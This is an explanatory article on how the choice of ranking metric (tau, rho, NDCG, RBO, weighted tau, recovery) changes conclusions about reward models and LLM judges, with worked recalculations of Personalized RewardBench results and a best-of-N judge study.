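# How the choice of ranking metric changes conclusions about preference models

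## What is being ranked, and the rules for scoring a ranking

A preference model predicts which of several outputs people prefer. Companies that build large language models use preference models in training and to pick among a system's answers, and testers use them to compare finished systems. Many preference models exist, so researchers rank these too. They usually start from a reference ranking, which they treat as correct because it comes from human votes, known right answers or measured results, and then score how closely each model reproduces it. There are several common scoring rules, and the choice of rule sometimes changes which model scores best.

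### Reward models, LLM judges and their uses

A reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a score, with higher scores for better responses. Developers usually make one by adding a small output layer to a language model and training it on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Annotators mark the better response in each pair, and training pushes its score above the other's.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to evaluate responses. It can grade a single response, which *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) calls direct assessment, or choose between two, which it calls pairwise comparison. A well-known judging prompt, reprinted in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), tells the model to be impartial, ignore the order and length of the answers, and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. The instruction about order is needed because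 order can change the verdict. When Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five judges each pair of responses in both orders, the two verdicts matched in only 79 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the judge. A reward model cannot be affected by order because, as *JudgeBench* (2024) explains, it scores each response separately and the higher score wins.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the training method in which reward models became standard. Lambert describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow users' requests. Second, they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Third, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores each response, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty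 usually keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. The reward model is a proxy for human raters, and its mistakes affect the policy.

Best-of-N sampling uses the same scores without changing the policy's weights (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*). The policy writes N responses to one prompt, and the reward model gives them scores r₁ to r_N. The user receives only the response with the highest score, so the order of the others has no effect on the result.

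### Responses, evaluators and systems

Papers in this field use the word "ranking" at three levels, and it is easy to apply a result from one level to another where it does not hold.

Ranking the responses to one prompt helps decide which answer to show a user or keep as training data. The responses are pieces of text, and there are often only a few to rank.

Researchers rank evaluators, meaning reward models and judges, to help people choose among them. Malik and colleagues scored more than 100 reward models on a benchmark. Developers consult such lists to choose a model for RLHF or best-of-N without running a full experiment on every candidate. Changing the scoring rule need not change the ranking. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks 21 LLM judges by fitting a Bradley-Terry model (explained below) to their results, and the order stayed stable under a different rating system.

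Rankings of whole AI systems, such as public leaderboards, help people decide which system to buy, deploy or hold back. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) uses "system" only for the model that performs a task and "judge" only for the model that compares such systems.

The confusion arises because each level is computed from the one before. A judge gives verdicts on responses, the verdicts are combined into a ranking of systems, and the judge is scored on how close that ranking is to a reference. Han and Kim measured both verdicts and system rankings on the same 4,000 comparisons among nine systems from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the responses of two anonymous systems. The judges' single verdicts agreed poorly with the human votes. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.05 to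 0.30. Yet two of the five judges each produced a ranking of the nine systems with only two of its 36 pairs out of order.

Averaging is part of the explanation. Each pair of systems that was compared had about 120 comparisons. Over that many, random errors largely cancel but a consistent bias does not. The judge with the lowest kappa, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, put 15 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. The kappa values also somewhat understate how well the judges did. The study removed human tie votes but let judges return ties, so every tie counted as a disagreement, and each human label was a single user's opinion.

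### Pairwise accuracy, Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

Suppose a reference ranking puts four responses in the order A, B, C, D, and evaluator P returns B, A, C, D. A list of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so this one has six: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. P has five of them in the right order.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the evaluator puts in the same order as the reference:

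pairwise accuracy = pairs in the same order / all pairs

For P this is 5/6, or 0.83. Kendall's tau subtracts the reversed pairs before dividing:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

P scores (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. When there are no ties, every pair that is not in the same order is in reversed order, and a line of algebra gives

tau = 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1

as Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) show in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*. The two measures therefore always put evaluators in the same order. Only the scale differs: random guessing earns about 0.5 in pairwise accuracy and about 0 in tau.

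This identity does not hold when there are ties. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for recovering a ranking from the answers of crowdworkers, some of them unreliable. On a set of reading passages, the best method had an accuracy of 70.0 per cent, which should mean a tau of 0.40, but the reported tau is 0.38. The likely cause is that some passages share a reading level, so pairs of them are left out of the accuracy figure but still count in the denominator of tau.

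Spearman's rho works from positions. Write d for the difference between an item's rank in one list and its rank in the other:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

In P's list A and B are each one place off, so the sum of d² is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. Because the formula squares the distances, one large move lowers rho more than several small ones. With five items, this is enough for rho and tau to order two lists differently. If the reference is A, B, C, D, E, the list B, C, D, A, E has three reversed pairs and a tau of 0.4, while C, B, A, E, D has four and a tau of 0.2. The first list scores higher on tau, but its rho is 0.4 and the second list's is 0.5, because A drops three places in the first list and contributes 9 of the 12 in its sum of d².

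Han and Kim's results show the measures side by side on real rankings. The counts of reversed pairs and the pairwise accuracies follow from tau by the formulas above.

| Judge | Kappa on single verdicts | System pairs reversed, of 36 | Pairwise accuracy | Tau | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
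| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Apart from ties, the judges are in the same order in every column, so the choice of rule does not affect which judge looks best here, but it does affect whether the judges meet a given threshold. Han and Kim preregistered a prediction that the median tau would exceed 0.8. The median was 0.67, so the prediction failed. If they had set the threshold at 0.8 in pairwise accuracy instead, the same rankings would have met it, with 0.83.

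### Fitting strengths to pairs

Pairwise accuracy, tau and rho all compare two finished lists. Often no list exists yet, only a pile of results saying that this item beat that one. The Bradley-Terry model turns such results into one strength for each item. It sets the chance that item i beats item j at

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

where s is a positive strength. If each strength is written as s = eᵘ, the same chance is 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ)), which depends only on the difference between the scores u. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

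Researchers fit the strengths by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. Suppose A beats B in three of four comparisons. If p is the chance that A wins, the probability of that record is proportional to p³(1 − p), which is largest at p = 3/4, so A's strength is three times B's. If B also beats C in three of four, the strengths of A, B and C are in the ratio 9 to 3 to 1. The model then gives A a 90 per cent chance of beating C, although the two were never compared.

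In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out two limits of the model. First, an item that has won every comparison gets no finite strength, because raising its strength always makes the record more probable. Analysts deal with this by adding a mild constraint or some fictitious results. Han and Kim add half a win in each direction to every pair of systems that met, so a record of four wins and no losses gives a ratio of 4.5 to 0.5, or nine to one. Second, no set of strengths can reproduce circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

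The same formula applies whether the items are language models or responses. On a leaderboard, each language model gets one strength. In a reward model, a neural network computes each response's score u from its text, so it can score responses that no annotator has seen. Developers train the network to minimise a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the annotator's choice. The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.29 when the preferred response leads by 1.1 points, and 1.39 when it trails by 1.1 points. Pairwise accuracy records only whether the preferred response scored higher, so a lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of 1.1. A developer who trains a reward model on this loss and then reports its pairwise accuracy has therefore used two different scoring rules.

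### Which errors cost most

Shejole and colleagues list as a drawback of tau that it treats every reversed pair as equally important. Whether that is a drawback depends on how the ranking is used. In the earlier example, the reference order of the four responses was A, B, C, D, and evaluator P ranked them B, A, C, D. Evaluator Q ranks them A, D, C, B, with the best response first and the other three in reverse order.

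| Rule | P: B, A, C, D | Q: A, D, C, B | Better evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.83 | 0.50 | P |
| Tau | 0.67 | 0.00 | P |
| Rho | 0.80 | 0.20 | P |
| Top-1 accuracy (is the first choice right?) | 0 | 1 | Q |

Q is the better evaluator for best-of-four sampling on this prompt because it selects A. P is better if a developer wants to keep the two best responses as training data, since it selects A and B, while Q selects A and D.

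How much P's mistake matters also depends on how far apart the true scores of A and B are. Weighted accuracy, which Shejole and colleagues report alongside plain accuracy, accounts for this by weighting each pair by the gap between the two items' true scores. Suppose the four responses have true scores of 9, 8, 3 and 1. The gaps add up to 29 and P's one reversed pair has a gap of 1, so P scores 28/29, or 0.97, while Q scores 0.52. If the true scores are instead 9, 3, 2 and 1 and both rankings stay the same, the gaps add up to 25. P's one error now has a gap of 6, while the gaps of Q's three errors total 4, so Q scores higher, 0.84 to 0.76.

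Differences in real results are often smaller than in constructed examples. On the reading passages in Shejole and colleagues' comparison, one method ranks fourth by accuracy and second by weighted accuracy, but the methods in those places differ by at most a few tenths of a percentage point, and the top method is the same under both rules.

On a long list, a judge can also get a high correlation from easy pairs, even if it cannot tell the top contenders apart. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns about this for search engines, where adding systems of widely varying quality raises the correlation. If a judge reverses the order of the four best of 20 systems and gets everything else right, only 6 of the 190 pairs are wrong. Tau is then 0.94 and rho is 0.98, even though the judge's first choice is actually the fourth-best system.

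Truncated-rank metrics, such as normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) and rank-biased overlap (RBO), give agreement near the top of a list more weight than agreement further down, as do weighted versions of tau. List-based probability models, such as the standard Plackett-Luce model, extend Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole lists by treating a ranking as a series of first choices among the remaining items.

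A scoring rule determines how much each kind of error counts. Tau counts every reversed pair equally, top-1 accuracy counts only a wrong first choice, and weighted accuracy weights each error by the size of the gap between the two items. Two rules can therefore produce different winners from the same data even when both are applied correctly. Thompson and colleagues, who study the automatic scoring of translations, write that the ranking of scoring methods depends on the rule used to compare them, and that nearly two decades of research have not produced a consensus on that rule. It is therefore worth asking of any published ranking of reward models, judges or AI systems whether another reasonable rule would have changed the winner, why, and what decision depended on the result.

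## Six reward models scored by four rank metrics

A benchmark for reward models is useful to a developer if the models that score well on it also give good results in use. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this for their own benchmark in *Personalized RewardBench*. They ranked six reward models by benchmark accuracy and by the quality of the answers they led to, then compared the two rankings using four metrics: NDCG, RBO, a weighted version of Kendall's tau, and Spearman's rho. On all four, the rankings agreed more closely for their benchmark than for two older ones.

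With only six reward models, a reader can recompute every figure by hand. Doing so shows that most of the leading benchmark's advantage comes from first place. Under plain tau, which is not among the four metrics, the three benchmarks tie in one of the two tests. The worked steps, chance levels and alternative versions below are new calculations from the paper's published numbers.

### Pairs that differ in what one user wants

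Personalized RewardBench measures whether a reward model can identify the answer that suits a particular person. Its 2,830 questions come from LaMP-QA, an earlier dataset that lists the aspects each asker wants covered. Each question is from a different user, and the topics are arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture.

For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers of up to 100 words, drawing on up to ten of the user's past posts. The prompt presented the aspects as things the user expected to see for the "chosen" answer, and as things to avoid for the "rejected" one. In one pair, a bored PhD student asks whether to tell their supervisor. The chosen answer recommends an open conversation with the supervisor, while the rejected one suggests changing the focus of the research and barely mentions the supervisor.

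Ma and colleagues wanted the two answers in each pair to differ in personal fit but be equally good otherwise. Human annotators rated both on a scale from 1 to 5. On personal fit, the chosen answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93 across the three domains and the rejected ones 1.44 to 1.49. General quality was closer but not equal. On society and culture, the chosen answers averaged 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. A reward model can therefore get some pairs right without any information about the user. In the main test, the models were given only the question and the answers, and the best accuracy in any domain was 75.94 per cent, by Gemini 3 Flash. When it was also given the user's profile and the list of aspects, it reached 98 to 99 per cent.

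### The six models in use

For the comparison with results in practice, Ma and colleagues used three reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and three from the InternLM2 family. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters. They chose a small policy so that any improvement would come from the reward model rather than the policy's own ability.

The first test used best-of-16 sampling. The second used the reward model to train a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, and the trained policy generated one answer per question. Ma and colleagues removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy. In both tests a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rated how well the final answer covered each aspect on the user's list.

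The table shows averages over the three domains, with each model's rank in brackets. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy, % | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 (1) | 0.2261 (1) | 0.3332 (1) |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 (6) | 0.2193 (2) | 0.3287 (2) |
| Skywork-1B | 66.9 (3) | 0.1904 (3) | 0.1653 (3) |
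| Skywork-3B | 66.8 (4) | 0.1895 (4) | 0.0933 (5) |
| Skywork-8B | 68.5 (2) | 0.1871 (5) | 0.1419 (4) |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 (5) | 0.1793 (6) | 0.0768 (6) |

Without any reward model, the policy averages 0.136. All six reward models improve on that in best-of-16, and the two smaller InternLM2 models are well ahead of the other four. The differences between models are much larger with PPO. Training against Skywork-3B or InternLM2-20B left the policy worse than it started, possibly because nothing kept it close to its starting point.

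These scores depend on the judge. Ma and colleagues report that the judge agreed with human raters on which answer was better in 97.5 per cent of the benchmark's pairs, but Gemini wrote those pairs to differ sharply in the respect being judged. A very small policy's answers are probably harder to tell apart.

### Three metrics that favour the top of the list

The case for weighting the top of a list is clearest when the list is long. In *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, Vigna (2014) ranked about four million pages of English Wikipedia by several measures of importance. Two of them, the number of incoming links and Google's PageRank, gave nearly the same top 20, but their tau was only 0.75 because they ranked the many obscure pages differently. Two other measures had a tau of 0.92, although one put the United States and the United Kingdom at the top and the other put a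 rural district in Iran and a remix album there.

NDCG, the first of the three top-weighted metrics that Ma and colleagues use, gives each item a value and reduces it the further down the list the item appears. With six models, the best in the reference has a relevance of 6, the next 5, and so on down to 1. The formulas are

gain = 2^relevance − 1

DCG = sum of gain / log₂(place + 1)

NDCG = DCG of the list / DCG of the reference order

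where places count from 1. The gains are 63, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1.

RBO comes from research on search engines. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, wanted to compare lists that are incomplete or share only some of their items, such as two engines' results for one query. At each depth d, the agreement A_d is the number of items that the two top-d lists have in common, divided by d. RBO is a weighted sum of these agreements:

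RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + A₂p + A₃p² + …)

The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top ranks. Ma and colleagues set p to 0.8 and stop the sum after six terms, the length of the list.

Weighted tau is the ordinary tau with a weight on each pair:

weighted tau = (weight of pairs in the same order − weight of pairs in reversed order) / weight of all pairs

Each pair has a weight of 1 / (sum of the two items' places), so a mistake about places 1 and 2 counts 1/3 and a mistake about places 5 and 6 counts 1/11. The places come from what the paper calls the first ranking. The published results match the formula only if the first ranking is the benchmark's list, not the reference.

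### Best-of-16 by hand

The reference list ranks the six models by best-of-16 score. The "shared" column counts the models that appear in both lists at or above that place.

| Place | Reference order | Gain | Benchmark order | Gain | Divide gain by | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | InternLM2-7B | 63 | InternLM2-7B | 63 | 1.000 | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | InternLM2-1.8B | 31 | Skywork-8B | 3 | 1.585 | 1 of 2 |
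| 3 | Skywork-1B | 15 | Skywork-1B | 15 | 2.000 | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | Skywork-3B | 7 | Skywork-3B | 7 | 2.322 | 3 of 4 |
| 5 | Skywork-8B | 3 | InternLM2-20B | 1 | 2.585 | 4 of 5 |
| 6 | InternLM2-20B | 1 | InternLM2-1.8B | 31 | 2.807 | 6 of 6 |

The discounted gains add up to 86.84 for the benchmark order and 94.59 for the reference order, so NDCG is 86.84/94.59 = 0.918. RBO is 0.2 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.667 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.512 + 0.8 × 0.410 + 1 × 0.328) = 0.573.

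Six of the 15 pairs are reversed. InternLM2-1.8B should be above four models that the benchmark ranks higher, and Skywork-8B should be below Skywork-1B and Skywork-3B. Plain tau is therefore (9 − 6)/15 = 0.20. When pairs are weighted by benchmark rank, the total weight is 2.408 and the reversed pairs make up 0.794 of it, so weighted tau is 0.341. For rho, InternLM2-1.8B is four places off, Skywork-8B three and InternLM2-20B one. The squared differences add up to 26, so rho is 1 − 156/210 = 0.257.

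The same two lists score from 0.20 to 0.92, depending on the metric. Much of that range comes from the metrics' scales, which have different zero points and maximums.

### What a random order would score

Random orders of the six models average 0.70 on this NDCG, and a completely reversed order still scores 0.50. Scores stay this high because the gain formula is steep, so the best model, InternLM2-7B, contributes 63 of the 94.59 points in the ideal total, or two thirds. Any order that puts it first scores at least 0.90, however it orders the rest, and any other order scores at most 0.875. A score above 0.9 therefore shows that the best model was ranked first, which happens by chance one time in six.

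The benchmark's score of 0.918 is not evidence that it ranks the five models other than InternLM2-7B well. Rankings that put InternLM2-7B first and order the other five at random score higher, averaging 0.944. The benchmark incorrectly orders six of the ten pairs among these five models.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, found a related problem with long lists. If items have grades on a fixed scale and the discount is logarithmic, NDCG approaches 1 for every ranking method as the list grows. They also proved that NDCG can still consistently distinguish the better of two substantially different methods. Their proof does not cover gains that double with each place, as in Ma and colleagues' version, but it still makes sense to compare one NDCG with another, or with the chance level, before calling it high.

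RBO's weights add up to 1 only over an infinite list. With p = 0.8, the first six add up to 0.738, so two identical lists of six models score 0.738 instead of 1. Random orders average 0.35. Even a reversed order scores 0.18, because agreement always reaches 1 at the last place when both lists contain the same items. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a list of seven.

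Two methods restore the familiar scale. Researchers usually report an extrapolated score, according to Corsi and Urbano (2024) in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*. For two complete lists of the same six models, extrapolation assumes that agreement stays at 1 beyond sixth place, which raises 0.573 to 0.835. Kriebel (2024), in *On Rank-Biased Overlap with Finite and Conjoint Domains*, instead divides by the largest sum that a finite list can reach, which gives 0.777. Neither method changes which benchmark scores higher, but a reader who compares 0.573 with an extrapolated score from another paper will think the agreement is weaker than it is.

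Weighted tau is easier to interpret because random orders score zero on average. Lombardo (2025), in *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients*, warns that for weighted correlations whose weights depend on both lists, this average can differ from zero, so a score of zero no longer means "no relation". Ma and colleagues take the weights from one list only, so reversing the other list changes only the sign of the score. The scores of each random order and its reverse therefore cancel out.

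### Two older benchmarks, and a change of winner

The two benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used for comparison are the two halves of an earlier dataset, PersonalRewardBench. One half comes from Chatbot Arena and the other from PRISM, a collection of feedback from people in many countries. The published scores are enough to work out how each half ranked the six models:

- Arena: InternLM2-20B, InternLM2-1.8B, InternLM2-7B, Skywork-1B, Skywork-3B, Skywork-8B
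- PRISM: InternLM2-20B, InternLM2-7B, InternLM2-1.8B, Skywork-1B, Skywork-8B, Skywork-3B

Both rank InternLM2-20B, the worst model, first. They order the other five models almost correctly, each reversing only one of the ten pairs. Personalized RewardBench ranks the best model first but orders the other five poorly.

| Rule, for best-of-16 | Personalized RewardBench | PRISM | Arena | Random average |
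|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 0.918 | 0.702 | 0.659 | 0.70 |
| RBO, six terms | 0.573 | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.35 |
| Weighted tau, benchmark's places | 0.341 | 0.017 | −0.074 | 0 |
| Weighted tau, reference's places | 0.277 | 0.434 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Rho | 0.257 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0 |
| Plain tau | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

On the four published metrics, both older benchmarks score close to a random order. RBO does not separate them because it counts how many of the right models are in the top two, regardless of which ones. Each benchmark has one of the two right models there, InternLM2-1.8B in Arena and InternLM2-7B in PRISM. NDCG separates them because it assigns InternLM2-7B twice the value of InternLM2-1.8B, and PRISM ranks InternLM2-7B higher than Arena does.

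Personalized RewardBench's RBO lead is exactly 0.2. This equals the weight of first place, 1 − p, because the three lists have the same agreement with the reference at every later depth. The lead would have been 0.1 if Ma and colleagues had set p to 0.9, and 0.5 if they had set it to 0.5.

The two rows for weighted tau differ only in whether the benchmark's ranking or the reference ranking supplies the weights, and this changes which benchmark scores highest. The older benchmarks' main error is to rank InternLM2-20B first when it belongs last, which reverses five pairs. Together these pairs weigh 1.093 under the benchmark's ranking, where they all involve first place, and 0.570 under the reference ranking, where they all involve last place. Personalized RewardBench's main error is to rank the second-best model last, and this error weighs more under the reference ranking. PRISM therefore comes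 first when the reference supplies the weights, with 0.434 against 0.277 for Personalized RewardBench.

The reversal appears in the PPO results as well as in best-of-16. The published weighted tau for PPO is 0.479 for Personalized RewardBench and 0.092 for PRISM. When the weights come from the reference instead, PRISM scores higher, with 0.527 against 0.354 for Personalized RewardBench. Under plain tau, the two tie at 0.33.

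Either choice of weights is defensible. Weights based on the benchmark's ranks penalise it for ranking a poor model highly, while those based on the reference's ranks penalise it for ranking a good one too low. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) treat the weights as part of the goal in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, which is about choosing which translation systems to evaluate further. They note that the weights can cover only the top model, only the top three, or the whole order with an emphasis on the top. A paper that reports a weighted tau should therefore give its weights, name the list they come from, and explain what decision they suit.

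The steep gains in NDCG also exaggerate the difference between the benchmarks. They make first place worth twice as much as second, although the top two models' measured best-of-16 scores are only 3 per cent apart. If those measured scores were used as the gains, NDCG would be 0.987 for Personalized RewardBench, 0.965 for PRISM and 0.963 for Arena, and a random ranking would average 0.969. Personalized RewardBench would still score highest, but its lead would be about 0.02 instead of more than 0.2.

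### Six models and a thousand pairs

Ma and colleagues conclude that performance on their benchmark "strongly correlates with downstream policy generation quality", but a rho of 0.257 from six models cannot support that. Six items have 720 possible orders, and only 12 of them reach a rho of 0.886, the threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level in a two-sided test. About a third of all orders reach 0.257. About a quarter reach the PPO result of 0.371, which is also far below the threshold.

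The paper anticipates the objection and argues that the rankings are robust and not products of chance, because each model's accuracy in each domain rests on 767 to 1,074 pairs, which gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly three percentage points either way. These intervals do at least show that InternLM2-1.8B is much worse than the other five models on these pairs.

The reply is weaker for the models in the middle. Skywork-1B and Skywork-3B differ by 0.1 percentage points in mean accuracy, well inside the margin of error. If they swapped ranks, plain tau on best-of-16 would fall from 0.20 to 0.07, but NDCG would fall only from 0.918 to 0.912.

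The paper also gives conflicting figures for Skywork-8B's mean accuracy. The figure is 68.5 per cent in the main results, but 62.0 per cent in an appendix table for the original wording of the answers, which was part of a test of whether rewording them affects accuracy. If the models were ranked by the figures in that table, Skywork-8B would be fourth instead of second, and rho would rise from 0.257 to 0.429.

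More pairs would fix these measurement problems, but the main objection is that the sample contains only six reward models, from two families. The claim is that reward models in general tend to do better in use when they score higher on the benchmark, and there are only six points from which to judge that relation, however many pairs are used. The confidence intervals also cover only the benchmark accuracies. The best-of-16 and PPO scores used as the reference have no intervals, and three of the best-of-16 scores lie within 0.0033 of one another.

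### One model or a shortlist

A developer choosing one of these six models would have picked the best one by following Personalized RewardBench and the worst one by following either older benchmark. In best-of-16, these two picks score 0.226 and 0.179, while a random pick would average 0.199. In PPO, they score 0.333 and 0.077, and training with the worse pick would have made the policy worse. The top-weighted metrics, in the form that Ma and colleagues used, reflect this difference between the benchmarks well. Plain tau does not, since it scores all three benchmarks the same on best-of-16.

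A developer who tried the top three models from any of the benchmarks would find the best one. The two older benchmarks both place InternLM2-7B and InternLM2-1.8B in their top three, while Personalized RewardBench includes only InternLM2-7B. This difference would matter to someone who needed a small, cheap reward model. InternLM2-1.8B is about a quarter of the size of InternLM2-7B and achieved 97 per cent of its best-of-16 score, but a developer using Personalized RewardBench to discard weak candidates would have dropped it first.

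Its results on arts and entertainment are the oddest in the study. There it chose the right answer in 48.5 per cent of the benchmark's pairs, no better than chance, yet it had the highest best-of-16 score of the six models. The two tasks may need different abilities, because the benchmark involves choosing between two polished answers from a strong model, while best-of-16 involves picking from rough answers by a very weak one. Six models are too few to show how often benchmark accuracy fails to predict best-of-16 performance in this way.

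## An LLM judge with a good correlation that picks poor answers

Before using an LLM judge for best-of-N sampling, a developer might check how well its scores correlate with reference scores across many answers to many prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested whether a judge that looks acceptable on this check also picks good answers. On 5,000 prompts the correlation was 0.47, close to the level that many teams consider safe, but the judge's choices achieved only 21.0 per cent of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

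The correlation is Pearson's r, which runs from −1 to 1 like tau and rho but uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. Landesberg calls it global because it pools the answers to all prompts.

### Recovery and top-1 accuracy

The prompts come from Chatbot Arena, and each has four answers from Meta's Llama models. Two come from one 70-billion-parameter model given identical instructions, a third comes from that model given different instructions, and the fourth comes from a 405-billion-parameter model. Each answer has a stored reference score between 0 and 1. The judge, which the paper names as OpenAI's GPT-5, scored every answer separately from 0 to 100. For each prompt, Landesberg selected the answer the judge scored highest and broke ties at random.

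The main measure of success is recovery:

recovery = (judge's choices − random choices) / (best choices − random choices)

where each term is the average reference score of the chosen answers over all prompts. Recovery is 0 per cent if the judge does no better than chance and 100 per cent if it always finds the best answer. Other figures in the paper imply that a random choice averaged about 0.76, the judge's choice 0.78 and the best answer 0.85. Top-1 accuracy was 31.6 per cent, against 25 per cent for random picking.

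Recovery takes into account how far the chosen answer's score falls below the best one, while top-1 accuracy does not. In an example from the paper, four answers have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice scores 0.74 on average, so a judge that picks the second-best answer has a recovery of −27 per cent. If the scores are instead 0.90, 0.89, 0.50 and 0.49, the same choice gives a recovery of 95 per cent, although top-1 accuracy is zero in both cases.

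### Agreement between prompts and within prompts

A global correlation can be high even if a judge always picks the worse answer. In this constructed example, two prompts have two answers each, and all scores are out of 100.

| Prompt | Answer | Reference | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| 1 | B | 80 | 90 | 50 |
| 2 | C | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | D | 20 | 30 | 50 |

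Judge X picks B and D, the worse answer both times. Its global correlation is still 0.95 because it gives high scores to both answers to the first prompt and low scores to both answers to the second. Judge Y picks the better answer both times, but its global correlation is only 0.16, so a developer who used global correlation to choose between them would choose the wrong judge.

The correlation splits into two parts as follows. First, take the average score for each prompt, so that every score is its prompt's average plus a deviation. In the reference scores, for example, A is 85 + 5 and B is 85 − 5. The deviations for each prompt add up to zero, so the covariance of all the scores is the covariance of the prompt averages plus the covariance of the deviations. Dividing by the standard deviations of the two sets of scores gives

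r = r_between × √(B_judge × B_reference) + r_within × √(W_judge × W_reference)

Here r_between is the correlation of the prompt averages, and r_within is the correlation of the deviations from them. For each set of scores, B is the share of the variance that lies between prompts, and W is the rest. For judge X, r_between is 1 and r_within is −1. B is 0.973 and W is 0.027 in both sets of scores, so r is 0.973 − 0.027 ≈ 0.95.

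Best-of-N sampling compares answers to the same prompt. They share one prompt average, so r_between has no effect on which answer wins.

In Landesberg's data, 74 per cent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 per cent of the variance in the reference scores came from differences between prompts. On some prompts, every model gave worse answers. The within-prompt correlation was 0.27, so agreement within prompts contributes only 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.06 to the overall correlation of 0.47. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts had good answers.

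The formula also implies that the global correlation is a weak measure of how well a judge selects answers. If the between-prompt part stayed at 0.41 and the variance shares did not change, the global correlation would be 0.41 for a judge that could not compare answers to the same prompt and only 0.63 for one whose deviations matched the reference perfectly.

The problem comes from pooling the prompts, not from Pearson's r in particular. Landesberg also computed tau separately for each prompt, and the average was 0.26, almost the same as the within-prompt r. The gap between the global and within-prompt correlations also depends on the data. On a set of 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, marked right or wrong, differences between prompts accounted for only 30 per cent of the variance in the reference labels. The global correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was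 0.30, but recovery was still only 30 per cent.

### What ties cost

The judge used only about 20 different scores, and it gave the same score to both answers in 67 per cent of pairs from the same prompt. When the scores differed, the better answer had the higher score 67.6 per cent of the time. If ties count as half right, as they would be on average with a random pick, its accuracy falls to 55.2 per cent. In a subsample of 500 prompts, at least two answers shared the top score 99 per cent of the time, so almost every final choice was partly random.

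Landesberg gives a benchmark for what selection could achieve without ties. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. With r_within at 0.27, an answer one standard deviation above average on the judge's scores is expected to be 0.27 standard deviations above average in quality. The answer with the top judge score therefore has, on average, 27 per cent of the best answer's lead over the average answer. Actual recovery was six percentage points lower, which Landesberg attributes to ties and other departures from the ideal case. Ties probably reduce recovery by more than six points in total, because they also lower the within-prompt correlation.

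Limiting a judge to 20 possible scores need not reduce recovery much. In a simulation with a fixed amount of noise, recovery was 57.6 per cent with continuous scores, 54.9 per cent with 20 levels and 40.8 per cent with five. The larger problem is that the judge gave similar answers the same few scores. In one check, Landesberg rounded the scores to 20 levels and found almost no change in recovery. But the judge was already using about 20 values, so the rounding changed little, which limits what we can learn from the check.

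### Comparing answers directly

One way to avoid ties is to show the judge two answers and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs and compared the verdicts with those implied by the separate scores.

| Method | Tied pairs | Right when not tied | Recovery, best of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

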